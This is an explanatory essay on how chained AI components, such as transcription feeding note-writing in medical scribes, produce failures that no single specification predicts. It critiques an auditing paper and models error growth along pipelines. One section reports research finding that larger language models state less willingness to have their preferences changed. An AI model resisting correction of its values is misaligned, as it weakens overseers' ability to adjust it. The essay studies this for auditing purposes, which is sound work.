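# How chains of processing steps make AI systems behave in ways their components do not predict

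## Pipelines, components and specifications

An AI product usually consists of several programs that work in sequence. One prepares data, another trains a model on it, and others adapt the model, supply it with documents, filter its output and display the result. These programs form a pipeline, a set of processing steps in which the output of one becomes the input of another. Different organisations often own different steps, and each owner describes its own step in a specification, which states what the step does, on which inputs and how reliably.

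Engineers rely on specifications because nobody has time to study every part of a large system. This works when the specifications of the parts are enough to predict how the whole system behaves, which may not be true of AI pipelines. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" for the cumulative effect of components acting on one another's inputs and outputs, and argue that auditors should examine cascades in their own right.

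### From training data to the doctor's screen

An ambient scribe is a tool that records a doctor's conversation with a patient, transcribes it and drafts a clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses a product of this kind to show how many organisations can contribute to one app. In its example, organisation A trains a large language model, a program that produces text from patterns it has learned in a huge body of writing. Organisation B, the app's developer, fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which comes from two unrelated hospitals, C and D. The four organisations and what they supply form an AI supply chain, the network that produces an AI product.

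The hospitals' datasets are components. The term covers any part that shapes the system's behaviour, so a model, a filter, a setting or a prompt (the written instructions that go to a model with its input) is a component too. A dataset's specification normally just gives the number of conversations, their language, and whether they are real or acted. This description can be accurate and still omit something that matters later. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of simulated consultations. In the two English-language sets, which follow Western practice, doctors spoke about twice as many words as patients and almost nobody interrupted. In the Hindi set, patients spoke slightly more than doctors, and 12% of turns contained an interruption. A developer who knew only the language and the number of conversations would not know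 about these differences.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. A change that a component makes to data, instructions or a model's parameters is called a transformation. Quantization is another transformation, in which B, or whichever company hosts the model, stores the parameters with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that the quantized model keeps the original's name although its numerical behaviour differs. People can therefore attribute the original's test results to a quantized model that nobody tested.

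During a patient's visit, speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript and labels the speakers. A language model turns the transcript into a note, typically under the four headings "subjective", "objective", "assessment" and "plan". The app passes the note to the patient's electronic health record, where it can inform prescriptions, billing and later clinical decisions. Each of these components, considered by its position in the pipeline, is a stage. Speech recognition is upstream of note-writing, and the health record is downstream of both.

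Control over the stages varies from product to product. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports that Singapore General Hospital developed its own scribe, Note Buddy, using speech recognition and OpenAI's GPT-4o model without fine-tuning. The hospital can rewrite its own software, but only OpenAI can change GPT-4o. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells the middle of the pipeline as a single service called HealthScribe, and healthcare software vendors build their applications around it. AWS lists six operations inside the service: transcribing the visit, identifying the speakers' roles, dividing the transcript into segments such as small talk and treatment plan, extracting medical terms, summarising, and linking the note back to the transcript. A vendor therefore sees one component where Amazon's engineers see at least six. According to Neumann and Singh, what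 counts as a component in any system depends on how far into it an observer can look.

HealthScribe's documentation is typical of what a specification contains. AWS states that the service works in US English, supports general medicine and orthopaedics, accepts audio of 16,000 samples per second or more, and returns a transcript file and a clinical-document file. AWS leaves it partly to buyers to find out how well the service will work in their clinics. In the documentation for *Amazon Transcribe*, its general transcription service, AWS recommends that customers assess any AI service on their own content for each use.

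Transcription accuracy is customarily measured by word error rate. AWS calculates this by adding up substitutions (wrong words), insertions (extra words) and deletions (missing words), then dividing the total by the number of words spoken. Note-writing has no measure this simple. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes transcription as a matter of fidelity to what people said, whereas a clinical note requires judgement about what is relevant and what a writer can safely omit. The standard therefore changes at the handoff, when the transcript becomes the language model's input.

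### Why the specifications may not add up

Suppose the transcriber's specification allows 2% wrong words. In a visit of 500 words, it may get any 10 wrong. Errors in words like "um" and "well" do no harm. But suppose the doctor says "do not stop the tablets" and the transcriber drops the "not". The language model receives only the text, and writes that the doctor advised the patient to stop the tablets. The note reverses the doctor's advice, even though one wrong word in 500 is well within the transcriber's limit and the summary is faithful to the transcript.

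Call the spoken words *x*, the transcript *y* and the note *z*. The transcriber's specification guarantees that *y* differs from *x* in at most 2% of the words, and the note-writer's specification guarantees that *z* is faithful to *y*. Together they guarantee only that *z* is faithful to *some* text within 2% of *x*. The doctor needs *z* to be faithful to *x* itself, which is a stronger condition because some texts within 2% of *x* mean the opposite. A better note-writer does not close this gap. A 1% limit for the transcriber does not close it either, because it still allows five errors, and any one of them could affect the "not".

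If five of the 500 words were critical and the ten errors fell at random, at least one critical word would be wrong in just under 10% of visits. Real errors may not fall at random, and unusual words such as drug names are an obvious weak point. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic, describes Dutch drafts in which the drug pantoprazole became "plant care" and nebivolol became "patient reports no fun". These anecdotes don't establish an error rate, but some builders have changed their metrics for this sort of reason. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed people at four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India, and one preferred an error rate for clinically important keywords. Another mainly tracked cost and time.

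A downstream check does not necessarily help. AWS explains that HealthScribe links every sentence of the note to the transcript so that users can verify it, but in the case of the tablets the link would lead to a line that also lacks the "not". The revision stage that *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) adds after the first draft has the same limit. It maps the concepts in the transcript, finds those that the draft omits and tells the model to add them, so it cannot restore a word that is missing from the transcript itself.

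Some experimental evidence suggests that AI scribes pass on errors made by human interpreters. In the simulated visits of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into their notes. They carried over 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in rendering the patient's speech, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in rendering the clinician's, plausibly because the recording also contained the clinician's own words in the language of the note. Twenty errors is a small sample, but the contrast makes sense because a stage can correct its input only if it has some other access to the original.

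Flaws in an early step can also be harmless. Ha and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, rated the transcripts and notes of six products separately. One product produced an "excellent" note from a transcript rated only "good". The weaker transcripts repeated or omitted words without affecting the overall content. Two other products had "excellent" transcripts, but one of them had only a "good" note, so a buyer who had seen only the transcript ratings could have picked the one with the weaker note. The effects of errors are even harder to predict in longer chains.

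This does not mean that most notes are dangerous. In a pilot that Taylor and colleagues describe in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They found omissions in 18%, but 94.7% were free of significant errors, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics (2026). The result in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) looks worse. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. Such figures depend heavily on how errors are counted, so a reliability figure in a specification means little without the counting rule. When the researchers kept the reviewing model and the evidence fixed, the model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of candidate errors under a strict instruction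 and 79.0% under a lenient one.

Neither study isolates the errors that come from combining stages. Some of the failures that Fox and colleagues found, such as a physical examination in the note of a telephone call, look like note-writing faults that a test of the note-writer alone could expose. A compositional failure appears when components are combined and is absent when each is tested alone. The lost "not" qualifies if "failure" means a breach of specification, since both components pass their own tests.

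The order of the stages can matter even when no stage makes an error. Rounding 2.4 to the nearest whole number and then multiplying by 10 gives 20, while multiplying first and then rounding gives 24. Rounding first discards 0.4, which the multiplication turns into a loss of 4. The same can happen in an AI medical scribe that has one stage to delete small talk and another to extract symptoms. Suppose a patient mentions, while chatting about her holiday, that she had to stop twice on the stairs. The symptom survives if extraction runs first, but may be lost if deletion does. Even a complete list of components with perfect specifications would not be enough to predict which happens without knowing how the components are arranged.

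### Three meanings of "cannot predict"

The claim that components "do not predict" a system's behaviour can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that no component's specification describes the behaviour. The behaviour may still be predictable from the specifications taken together. Neither the rule for rounding nor the rule for multiplying includes a result of 20, but anyone who has both rules and knows their order can work it out on paper. Similarly, anyone who compared the two scribe specifications could see that a lost "not" might reverse a note, though they could not tell in which visit this would happen. A specification for the whole pipeline could deal with the problem.

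A stronger claim is that no party foresaw the behaviour, although someone with full access could have. Hopkins and colleagues draw the supply chain as a graph, with an arrow from each component to whatever depends on it. An organisation typically knows the components that feed directly into its own, and perhaps those one step further back. Suppose organisation A's training data also went into the dataset that B uses for fine-tuning, without B knowing. The finished model may then be overconfident on the material it was trained on twice. Someone with the whole graph could have warned B of this risk.

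Cesarano and Monperrus describe many such dependencies that no version list records. A prompt may depend on a model formatting its answers in a certain way, and stop working properly when the provider changes the model. Outside evaluators have even less information. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that the algorithms behind scribes are proprietary, so evaluators have to rely on measures of output. This limits them to end-to-end tests, which examine the whole system's output but not the stages in between. Fox and colleagues could not even obtain a version identifier for any of the three products they studied.

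The strongest claim is that nobody could predict the behaviour without running the whole system, however much access they had. The argument for this is that trained models differ from ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that an engineer can read a script or a prompt template and infer what it does, but nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting its parameters. If the "not" is missing from a transcript, for example, a particular model might write "stop the tablets", or it might write "continue" because the rest of the conversation suggests that meaning. Even with all the parameters available, the practical way to find out is to run the model on that transcript. Filters make prediction harder because they can block or rewrite the answer or make the model try again, so the deployed system may behave quite differently from the model alone.

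This claim is also the hardest to establish, because a behaviour that nobody predicted may still have been predictable. Better methods of analysis might make it possible to predict some of these cases.

Writers on AI supply chains often call the effects of combination "emergent", and Neumann and Singh use the word for effects that arise "just through the act of combining functions". In this sense, an emergent property is one that belongs to the combination and to none of the parts alone. It need not be mysterious or even surprising. The 20 in the rounding example is emergent, and it is easy to explain.

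## The cascading-effects argument and what it cites

Neumann and Singh wrote their paper for people who audit AI systems. It appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. It contains an argument, an invented example and almost 200 references, but no experiment, so its strength depends on whether the reasoning holds and the references support it.

The authors do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

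1. An AI product contains many components besides its model, and different organisations control them.
2. These components change one another's inputs and outputs, so one can amplify, weaken or cancel the effect of another.
3. Some of the resulting behaviour does not appear when an auditor tests each component alone.
4. An auditor who tests the finished application may see this behaviour but often cannot tell what caused it, and may miss it altogether if nobody thought to test for it.
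5. Typically, no organisation can see or control the whole chain.

Therefore, auditors should examine the interactions between components directly, as well as testing models and applications.

Neumann and Singh's conclusion is modest, since they want to add to existing audits, not replace them. Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, and an ordinary medical scribe satisfies both. Premise 3 needs only one real example to be true, but one example would not tell auditors how much of a limited budget to spend on interactions. They would need to know how often interactions cause harm, and the paper gives no figure.

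### Why supply chains are hard to audit

Neumann and Singh describe three properties of AI supply chains that hinder auditors. The first is non-modularity, which they explain by comparing a salad with a soup. A diner can pick the tomato out of a salad but not out of a blended soup.

Opacity means that each organisation sees little beyond the components it manages. Releasing a model's parameters publicly helps only partly, because the software around the model may stay closed. A hospital could have every parameter of the model in its scribe and still not know what instructions the app's developer adds to each request.

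Dynamism means that the chain can change while it is running. In one of the paper's examples, a content-moderation service checks a post. If it finds a violation, the post goes to services that deal with sanctions, and otherwise it goes out to readers. AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps and tools, can vary the chain even more. An agent might search for an online service in the middle of a task and use one that no auditor had listed.

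Organisations could reduce opacity by sharing more information, but dynamism would remain even if they shared everything, because nobody can list in advance all the components an agent will pick.

### What components do to one another

The paper sorts transformations into five kinds. The examples below apply them to a medical scribe.

| Kind | What the component does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | A retrieval system adds the patient's current prescriptions to the model's input |
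| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes its input | The developer fine-tunes the model on hospital conversations |
| End-user contextual | Brings in information about the individual user | The app applies one doctor's stored preference for short notes |
| Restrictive | Removes or suppresses material | A filter deletes small talk from the transcript |
| Presentational | Changes the format or arrangement | A template sorts the note under four headings |

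These categories overlap. For example, an instruction never to suggest a diagnosis is both behavioural and restrictive. The list is also incomplete. Neumann and Singh mention other effects, such as caching (reusing a stored answer) and routing (choosing which component handles a request).

We cannot tell which transformations will clash just from knowing what kind each one is. Suppose a doctor asks for notes of under 100 words and the hospital tells the same model to list every drug with its dose. The model can follow both instructions for a patient on two drugs, but may not be able to for a patient on fifteen. Neumann and Singh point out that components often have ranks, so a higher-ranking instruction overrides a lower one. Depending on the ranks, the doctor gets either a long note or a short one with drugs missing, even though neither instruction is faulty in itself.

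The authors look at such cases in two ways. The "component cascade" follows the effects from one component to the next. An auditor needs it to find the fault, which here would be the conflict between the two instructions. The "stakeholder cascade" follows the people and organisations behind the components, and an auditor needs it to find somebody who can repair the fault. In this case, the doctor wrote one instruction, the hospital wrote the other, and a third party may have decided which takes priority.

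### What separate tests miss

Neumann and Singh divide existing audits into two groups. Some test the model, either with standard sets of questions or by varying one component, such as a safety filter, while keeping the rest mostly unchanged. Others test the finished application through user studies, simulated tasks or checks of legal compliance.

Varying one component at a time cannot detect an interaction. Suppose an app makes serious errors in 1% of cases. With a new prompt the figure is 2%, and with a new filter instead it is still 1%. An auditor who has tested each change separately might expect about 2% with both, but the true figure could be 15%. Let *f*(*p*, *q*) be the error rate, where *p* is 1 for the new prompt and 0 for the old one, and *q* does the same for the filter. The size of the interaction is

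*f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0) = 15 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 13 percentage points.

If the two changes simply added up, the result would be zero. The separate tests give three of the four numbers. The missing one, *f*(1,1), is for the product people will use. A researcher could establish premise 3 by running all four versions of a real system. Neumann and Singh report no such measurement.

In the main text, they acknowledge that application audits may detect some effects of interaction without identifying the cause. In a table of technical problems, they make the stronger claim that components can create behaviours that "escape both" model audits and application audits. The weaker claim is easier to accept, because an application test runs all the active components together and so includes their interactions whether or not the tester knows about them. An effect escapes only if the test leaves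 out the conditions that trigger it, though this may happen often.

### The mental-health chatbot

The paper's main illustration is a hypothetical chatbot that gives a company's employees mental-health support. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The company's database retrieves her recent messages, which mention project deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service then classifies her situation as a mental-health crisis. A crisis-intervention plan goes to the company's server, which passes it with the background information to an open-weight model, one whose parameters are publicly available. The model writes a therapeutic response to a crisis, and there is now a formal report about an employee who had a moment of stress.

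Each component behaves sensibly, given what it receives. The model's input includes a crisis plan, so it is reasonable for the model to treat the situation as a crisis. Likewise, the scribe responds sensibly to its input when it faithfully summarises a transcript with a missing "not".

It is less clear that this is a compositional failure. If the crisis detector would have given the same verdict on "I'm feeling overwhelmed" alone, it is too sensitive, and its owner could discover this by testing it alone. The failure comes from the combination only if the detector judges the short message correctly and goes wrong when the database adds the late-night messages. This is plausible because the detector's owner may have measured its accuracy on single messages, in which case a message with several days of work history attached would fall outside its specification. Neumann and Singh don't say which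 of these happened or which component files the report. A rule that turns every positive verdict into a formal report would also contribute to the failure, and might be the easiest part to change.

An invented example can show what the authors mean by a cascade, but evidence that cascades happen in practice has to come from the works they cite.

### The evidence for "performance degradation"

Neumann and Singh cite Hopkins and colleagues as evidence of "performance degradation on sequential chains of small AI models", but the cited paper does not support the claim. Hopkins and colleagues built chains of small neural networks, but they measured how faithful the explanations of the networks' decisions were when each organisation had to rely on explanations from its suppliers. In a footnote, they say that the models' performance does not affect their results, and that they could have run the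 experiment on randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing and so have no performance to degrade.

The same study also has a fairness experiment that does deal with performance. But that experiment is about a developer fine-tuning a model that someone else trained to be fair, not about a chain of models passing outputs to one another.

Neumann and Singh cite the study again for the claim that components can amplify one another's effects. The study supports this claim better, because Hopkins and colleagues prove that errors in explanations can grow along a chain. However, an explanation can be wrong even when the result is right. For example, a doctor might receive an accurate note with a misleading account of why the software wrote it.

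The mistake weakens the paper more than a wrong reference usually would, because this appears to be its only citation for a measured decline along a chain of models. Premise 3 may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

### Two meanings of "non-modular"

Neumann and Singh took the soup comparison from a 2023 paper by the same six researchers who later wrote the study of explanations. In the later study, Hopkins and colleagues give a formal definition of non-modularity. Let *C* be the operation that combines the parts *h*₁, *h*₂, … into a finished product. The chain is non-modular if there is a different set of parts *h*′₁, *h*′₂, … such that

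*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂, …) = *C*(*h*′₁, *h*′₂, …).

Someone who has only the finished product then cannot work out which set of parts produced it. The formal definition is about this problem of tracing a result back to its parts, but Neumann and Singh use the word for the emergent effects of combining components.

A chain can be non-modular in the formal sense and still be completely predictable. Suppose one stage adds 3 to a number and the next adds 4. Anyone who knows both stages can predict that the chain adds 7, but someone who sees only that the chain adds 7 cannot tell whether the stages added 3 and 4 or 2 and 5.

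An answer can also be easy to trace but hard to predict. If a laboratory runs all 100 combinations of ten models and ten prompts on the same question and every answer is different, the researchers can use a table of the results to look up which model and prompt produced any answer. But nobody could have filled in that table beforehand by reading the specifications, and if someone writes an eleventh prompt, the researchers will have to run it with all ten models.

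The two problems also have different remedies. A doctor who reads that the patient should stop the tablets cannot tell from the note whether the transcriber or the language model dropped the "not". If the app saves the transcript, she can find out in a minute. But saving transcripts would not help anyone predict the next such error. Predicting it requires testing the components together.

Neumann and Singh use both meanings in a single paragraph. They write that it may be unclear which ingredient made the soup taste wrong, which is a problem of tracing, and that the combination itself may taste wrong, which is a new effect. Hopkins and colleagues may have encouraged the confusion by introducing modularity with a comparison to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected. That comparison illustrates whether parts change in combination, but not whether anyone can identify them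 afterwards.

The formal definition is also very easy to satisfy. The two stages that add 3 and 4 could be cells in a spreadsheet. If a spreadsheet is non-modular, non-modularity cannot be what makes AI supply chains unusually hard to audit. Effects that appear only when components are combined would be a better reason, but the soup comparison does not show how common or serious they are.

### Are failures inevitable?

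The paper's boldest claim is that unintended failures become "inevitable" when components interact in ways that no single organisation can observe. It cites *Normal Accidents*, a book by the sociologist Charles Perrow, first published in 1984 after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

Perrow argued that accidents are a normal property of systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that the operators did not expect and cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that events follow each other with so little slack that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow's examples of complex but loosely coupled systems included universities, where people can usually contain a problem before it spreads. By "normal" he meant that the design of systems with both features makes accidents impossible to rule out, not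 that accidents are frequent.

Neumann and Singh give reasons to think that AI supply chains are complex, but they say little about coupling, which varies from product to product. A medical scribe is fairly loosely coupled if the doctor reads the draft before signing it, because she has time to notice that the patient should keep taking the tablets. In the chatbot story, nobody seems to check the verdict before the report is produced. An agent that can delete files or send payments within seconds is even more tightly coupled. Perrow's theory therefore supports the word "inevitable" much better for the agent than for the scribe.

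Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These "high-reliability organisations" ran complex, tightly coupled systems and had few serious accidents. The group attributed this to constant training, backup systems, open reporting of mistakes and letting the person with the most relevant expertise take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank. If the group was right, good organisation can make failures rare even in the kind of system that worried Perrow.

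The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The people in charge of these weapons had strong reasons to be careful, yet Sagan found a series of close calls and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. In 1968, a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near a missile-warning radar station at Thule, in Greenland. Part of the crew's job was to watch the station and report whether an attack had destroyed it, as a backup to prevent false alarms. If the plane had crashed on the station itself, the sudden loss of contact might have looked like an attack.

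Sagan's point about backups applies to AI pipelines, where an extra safety filter is also an extra component that can interact with the rest. But his evidence doesn't settle whether accidents are inevitable. None of the close calls led to an accidental nuclear war, which is what the optimists would have hoped for. The claim also seems hard to disprove without a time limit, since a believer can always say that the accident hasn't happened yet.

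The Berkeley research may be harder to apply to AI supply chains than to aircraft carriers. A navy can train everyone on a ship and require them to report mistakes, but a hospital has no such control over the company that trained its scribe's model. So Premise 5, that nobody controls the whole chain, is a better argument for pessimism than complexity alone.

Engineers can nevertheless look for dangerous interactions before they cause harm. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method safety engineers already use for complex technical systems. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Finally, they ask when each control action would be unsafe, for instance because it comes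 too late or in the wrong circumstances, and what could cause this.

Analysts could apply the method to the chatbot system without running it. They would start from a loss, such as damage to an employee's privacy or career. Opening a formal case is a control action that is unsafe when there is no crisis. The analysts would look for ways this could happen, and might notice that nobody has tested the detector on the information the database adds. They could then require a person to confirm each case before the report goes on file.

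Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three AI systems, including one that predicts sepsis in premature babies, and found that it needed only a few adaptations. Their evidence is their own experience of carrying out the analyses. It suggests that analysts can foresee some interactions missing from every component's specification, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the method prevents. "Hard to rule out" would describe the remaining interactions better than "inevitable", and the change would not weaken Neumann and Singh's conclusion. In their next sentence, they write more cautiously that such failures *can* emerge in any complex system.

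### Do larger models resist change?

Under the heading "Scaling Resistance", Neumann and Singh state that models become less willing to modify their core behaviours and preferences as they grow. They infer that there may be fundamental limits to how far other components can reshape a model's responses. They cite *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers used many such choices to calculate a score, or utility, for each outcome.

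To study openness to change, the researchers added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later be reversed. A reversal counted as more severe the further apart the two things were in utility. The researchers then measured the correlation between a reversal's severity and the utility that the model's choices assigned to it. A lower correlation means the model tends to choose against severe reversals. The correlation fell as models became larger.

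This supports part of the entry, since larger models expressed less willingness to have their preferences changed. But the experiment recorded stated preferences and did not test whether anyone could change them. Mazeika and colleagues write that their results "do not indicate that present-day models actively resist interventions on their values". Stated preferences also only imperfectly predict what models do. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest models picked the option with the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time.

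The same paper reports changing a model's preferences by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This one result does not show that larger models are equally easy to change. To find out, someone would have to fine-tune models of different sizes in the same way and compare the results. Neumann and Singh's bibliography includes a 2024 paper, *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which sounds more relevant, but they do not cite it for this claim.

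If the entry were true, it would probably weaken the argument for auditing interactions. A model that other components can hardly influence will behave much the same in every product, so tests of the model alone will be a good guide to its behaviour. The argument is stronger if prompts, fine-tuning and retrieved documents change a model's behaviour a lot.

Some components, however, work regardless of how the model responds. A filter that deletes a sentence after the model has written it works equally well on a resistant model. Resistance could also cause unexpected behavior. If a developer tests a safety instruction on a small model and then switches to a larger one that is less responsive to it, the instruction may stop working although nobody has edited it. This would be an interaction between model and prompt, but Mazeika and colleagues did not test for it.

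### Would an end-to-end test be enough?

A sceptic could accept most of this and still see no need for a new kind of audit, because users encounter only the finished product and auditors can test that. Fox and colleagues found failures in commercial scribes this way, without needing to know how the components interacted.

Neumann and Singh anticipate the objection. They agree that testing the whole application avoids having to trace effects through the chain, but reply that it shows the outcome without explaining it. A hospital choosing between two scribes may need only the outcomes, but the company that has to repair the scribe needs the cause. If it blames the language model for notes that reverse the doctor's advice, it may pay for a better model and keep getting the same errors from the transcriber.

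But if end-to-end tests lacked only an explanation, as this reply implies, they would be enough to detect danger, and studying cascades would matter mainly for repairs. Neumann and Singh have a better reply in their remark that application tests may miss behaviour the testers did not envisage. Knowing the components helps testers design better end-to-end tests. Suppose someone tests the mental-health chatbot from a new account. The database has no late-night messages to retrieve, so the detector may never report a crisis. To find the problem, the tester has to create an account with a suitable history, and she will think of this only if she knows that the detector uses the database.

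If Amazon tests HealthScribe end to end, from audio to finished note, the test still leaves out everything a vendor adds when building the service into a larger product. The sceptic's argument therefore works only for a test of the final product, with the settings its users have.

Access is a more serious difficulty for Neumann and Singh. An audit of interactions requires some view of the components, while an end-to-end test requires little more than an account. Neumann and Singh themselves state in premise 5 that hardly anyone can see all the components. They recommend research on ways to track data and transformations at the points where components meet, but an outside auditor could use such records only if the organisations on both sides of each handoff agreed to keep and share them.

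## How errors grow or shrink along a chain

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In general, *n* independent steps that each have probability *p* of success will all succeed with probability *pⁿ*, so a chain of reliable steps can be unreliable. At 95% per step, a chain of fifty steps would succeed less than 8% of the time.

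The rule assumes that steps fail independently, that no later step repairs an earlier error, and that one failed step ruins the whole result. Real pipelines can break all three assumptions. If all ten steps fail on the same visits, perhaps because those patients speak an unusual dialect, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same visit, the chain succeeds only 50% of the time. Ten steps that are each 95% accurate can therefore produce any overall success rate from 50% to 95%, even if no step repairs an error. Some failures don't matter, such as a small-talk filter leaving in a remark about the weather, and steps like this don't belong in the multiplication.

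*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the product rule to calculate the number of steps at which a model's chance of finishing a task without a mistake drops below one half. This number is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), rounded up, where *p* is the model's accuracy on each step. It is 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small in a test of single steps, but it can let a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

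The researchers then tested whether language models have a constant accuracy per step. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models were also much better at only looking up numbers, or only adding them, than at doing both.

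Part of the decline could come from the conversation getting longer. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but they also got worse when some were wrong. Because one failure made the next more likely, multiplying first-turn accuracies would have given too optimistic a forecast.

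Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering avoided this problem, keeping the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that don't reason this way, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. The information passed between steps can therefore matter as much as the quality of each step.

### Stages that amplify and stages that damp

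The product rule treats each step as either right or wrong, but many errors have a size, which the next stage can increase or reduce. Let *e*(*i*) be the size of the error after stage *i*. A simple model of a chain is

*e*(*i*+1) ≤ *L*·*e*(*i*) + *ε*

Here *ε* is the most error that a stage adds by itself, and *L* is the largest factor by which it can multiply a difference in its input. The inequality follows from comparing the real stage with a perfect one. If both receive the same faulty input, their outputs differ by at most *ε*. The perfect stage's output for the faulty input differs from its output for the correct input by at most *L*·*e*(*i*). The total error cannot exceed the sum of these two differences.

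Suppose that the first input is correct, so *e*(0) = 0, and that every stage has *ε* = 0.01. The table gives the resulting bounds for three values of *L*.

| Number of stages | *L* = 2 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.0175 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.0188 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.0194 |

After five stages, the bound is 0.31 with *L* = 2 and about 0.019 with *L* = 0.5, although the stages in both chains are equally accurate. Each additional stage roughly doubles the bound when *L* = 2, but the bound never exceeds 0.02 when *L* = 0.5.

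A stage's accuracy is not enough to tell which kind of chain it belongs to. Testers usually measure accuracy on correct inputs, which gives an estimate of *ε*. To estimate *L*, they would have to run the stage on pairs of slightly different inputs and compare the outputs. Their estimate of *ε* may also be too low, because in the inequality *ε* must hold for faulty inputs too, which the test may not have included.

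In the earlier rounding example, the stage that multiplies by 10 never makes a mistake, so its *ε* is zero, but its *L* is 10. In the running-total task, *L* is 1, because a total that is wrong by 5 stays wrong by 5 as the model adds further numbers correctly. A stage that averages four readings has an *L* of a quarter if only one of them can be wrong.

The value of *L* also affects which stages are most worth improving. With five stages and *L* = 2, the 0.01 that the first stage adds doubles four times and contributes 0.16 to the final bound, while the last stage contributes only 0.01. With *L* = 0.5, the first stage contributes less than 0.001. It therefore makes sense to work on the early stages of an amplifying chain and the late stages of a damping one.

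The recursion gives a worst case, so a chain with a large *L* may still work well on most inputs. It also requires a measure of error size, which is difficult to define for text. If we count wrong words, the medical scribe's note-writer has a very large *L* at the lost "not", which reversed the doctor's advice, and an *L* near zero at an "um". If we measure differences in meaning instead, *L* might be close to 1, but we could no longer use the transcriber's word error rate as its *ε*.

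### Explanations passed down a chain

The proof by Hopkins and colleagues that errors in explanations can grow along a chain has a similar form. They consider a hiring system in which one company's software reads scanned CVs, another's extracts the facts, a third's predicts how good each candidate is, and an employer's tool turns the prediction into a recommendation. If the employer has to explain its decisions, it could query the suppliers' models hundreds or thousands of times to find out what affects each applicant's score. This would be expensive, so it relies on explanations from its suppliers.

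The theorem is about local linear explanations, which estimate how much the output for a particular applicant would change if each feature changed slightly. A common method, LIME, makes small random changes to the input and fits a linear formula to the results. The estimate contains some error because LIME tries only a limited number of changes.

Each company uses the chain rule from calculus to combine its supplier's explanation with its own, which multiplies the effects. Suppose an extra year of experience raises a candidate's predicted quality by 2 points, and each point of quality raises the hiring score by 3. The extra year then raises the hiring score by 6. If both estimates are 10% too high, the employer will calculate 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high.

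For a chain of *d* companies, let *S*(*d*) be the expected squared error in the explanation from the company furthest upstream, and *S*(1) the expected squared error in the employer's final explanation. Theorem 1 says that

*S*(1) ≤ *K*ᵈ⁻¹·*S*(*d*) + *c*·(1 + *K* + … + *K*ᵈ⁻²)

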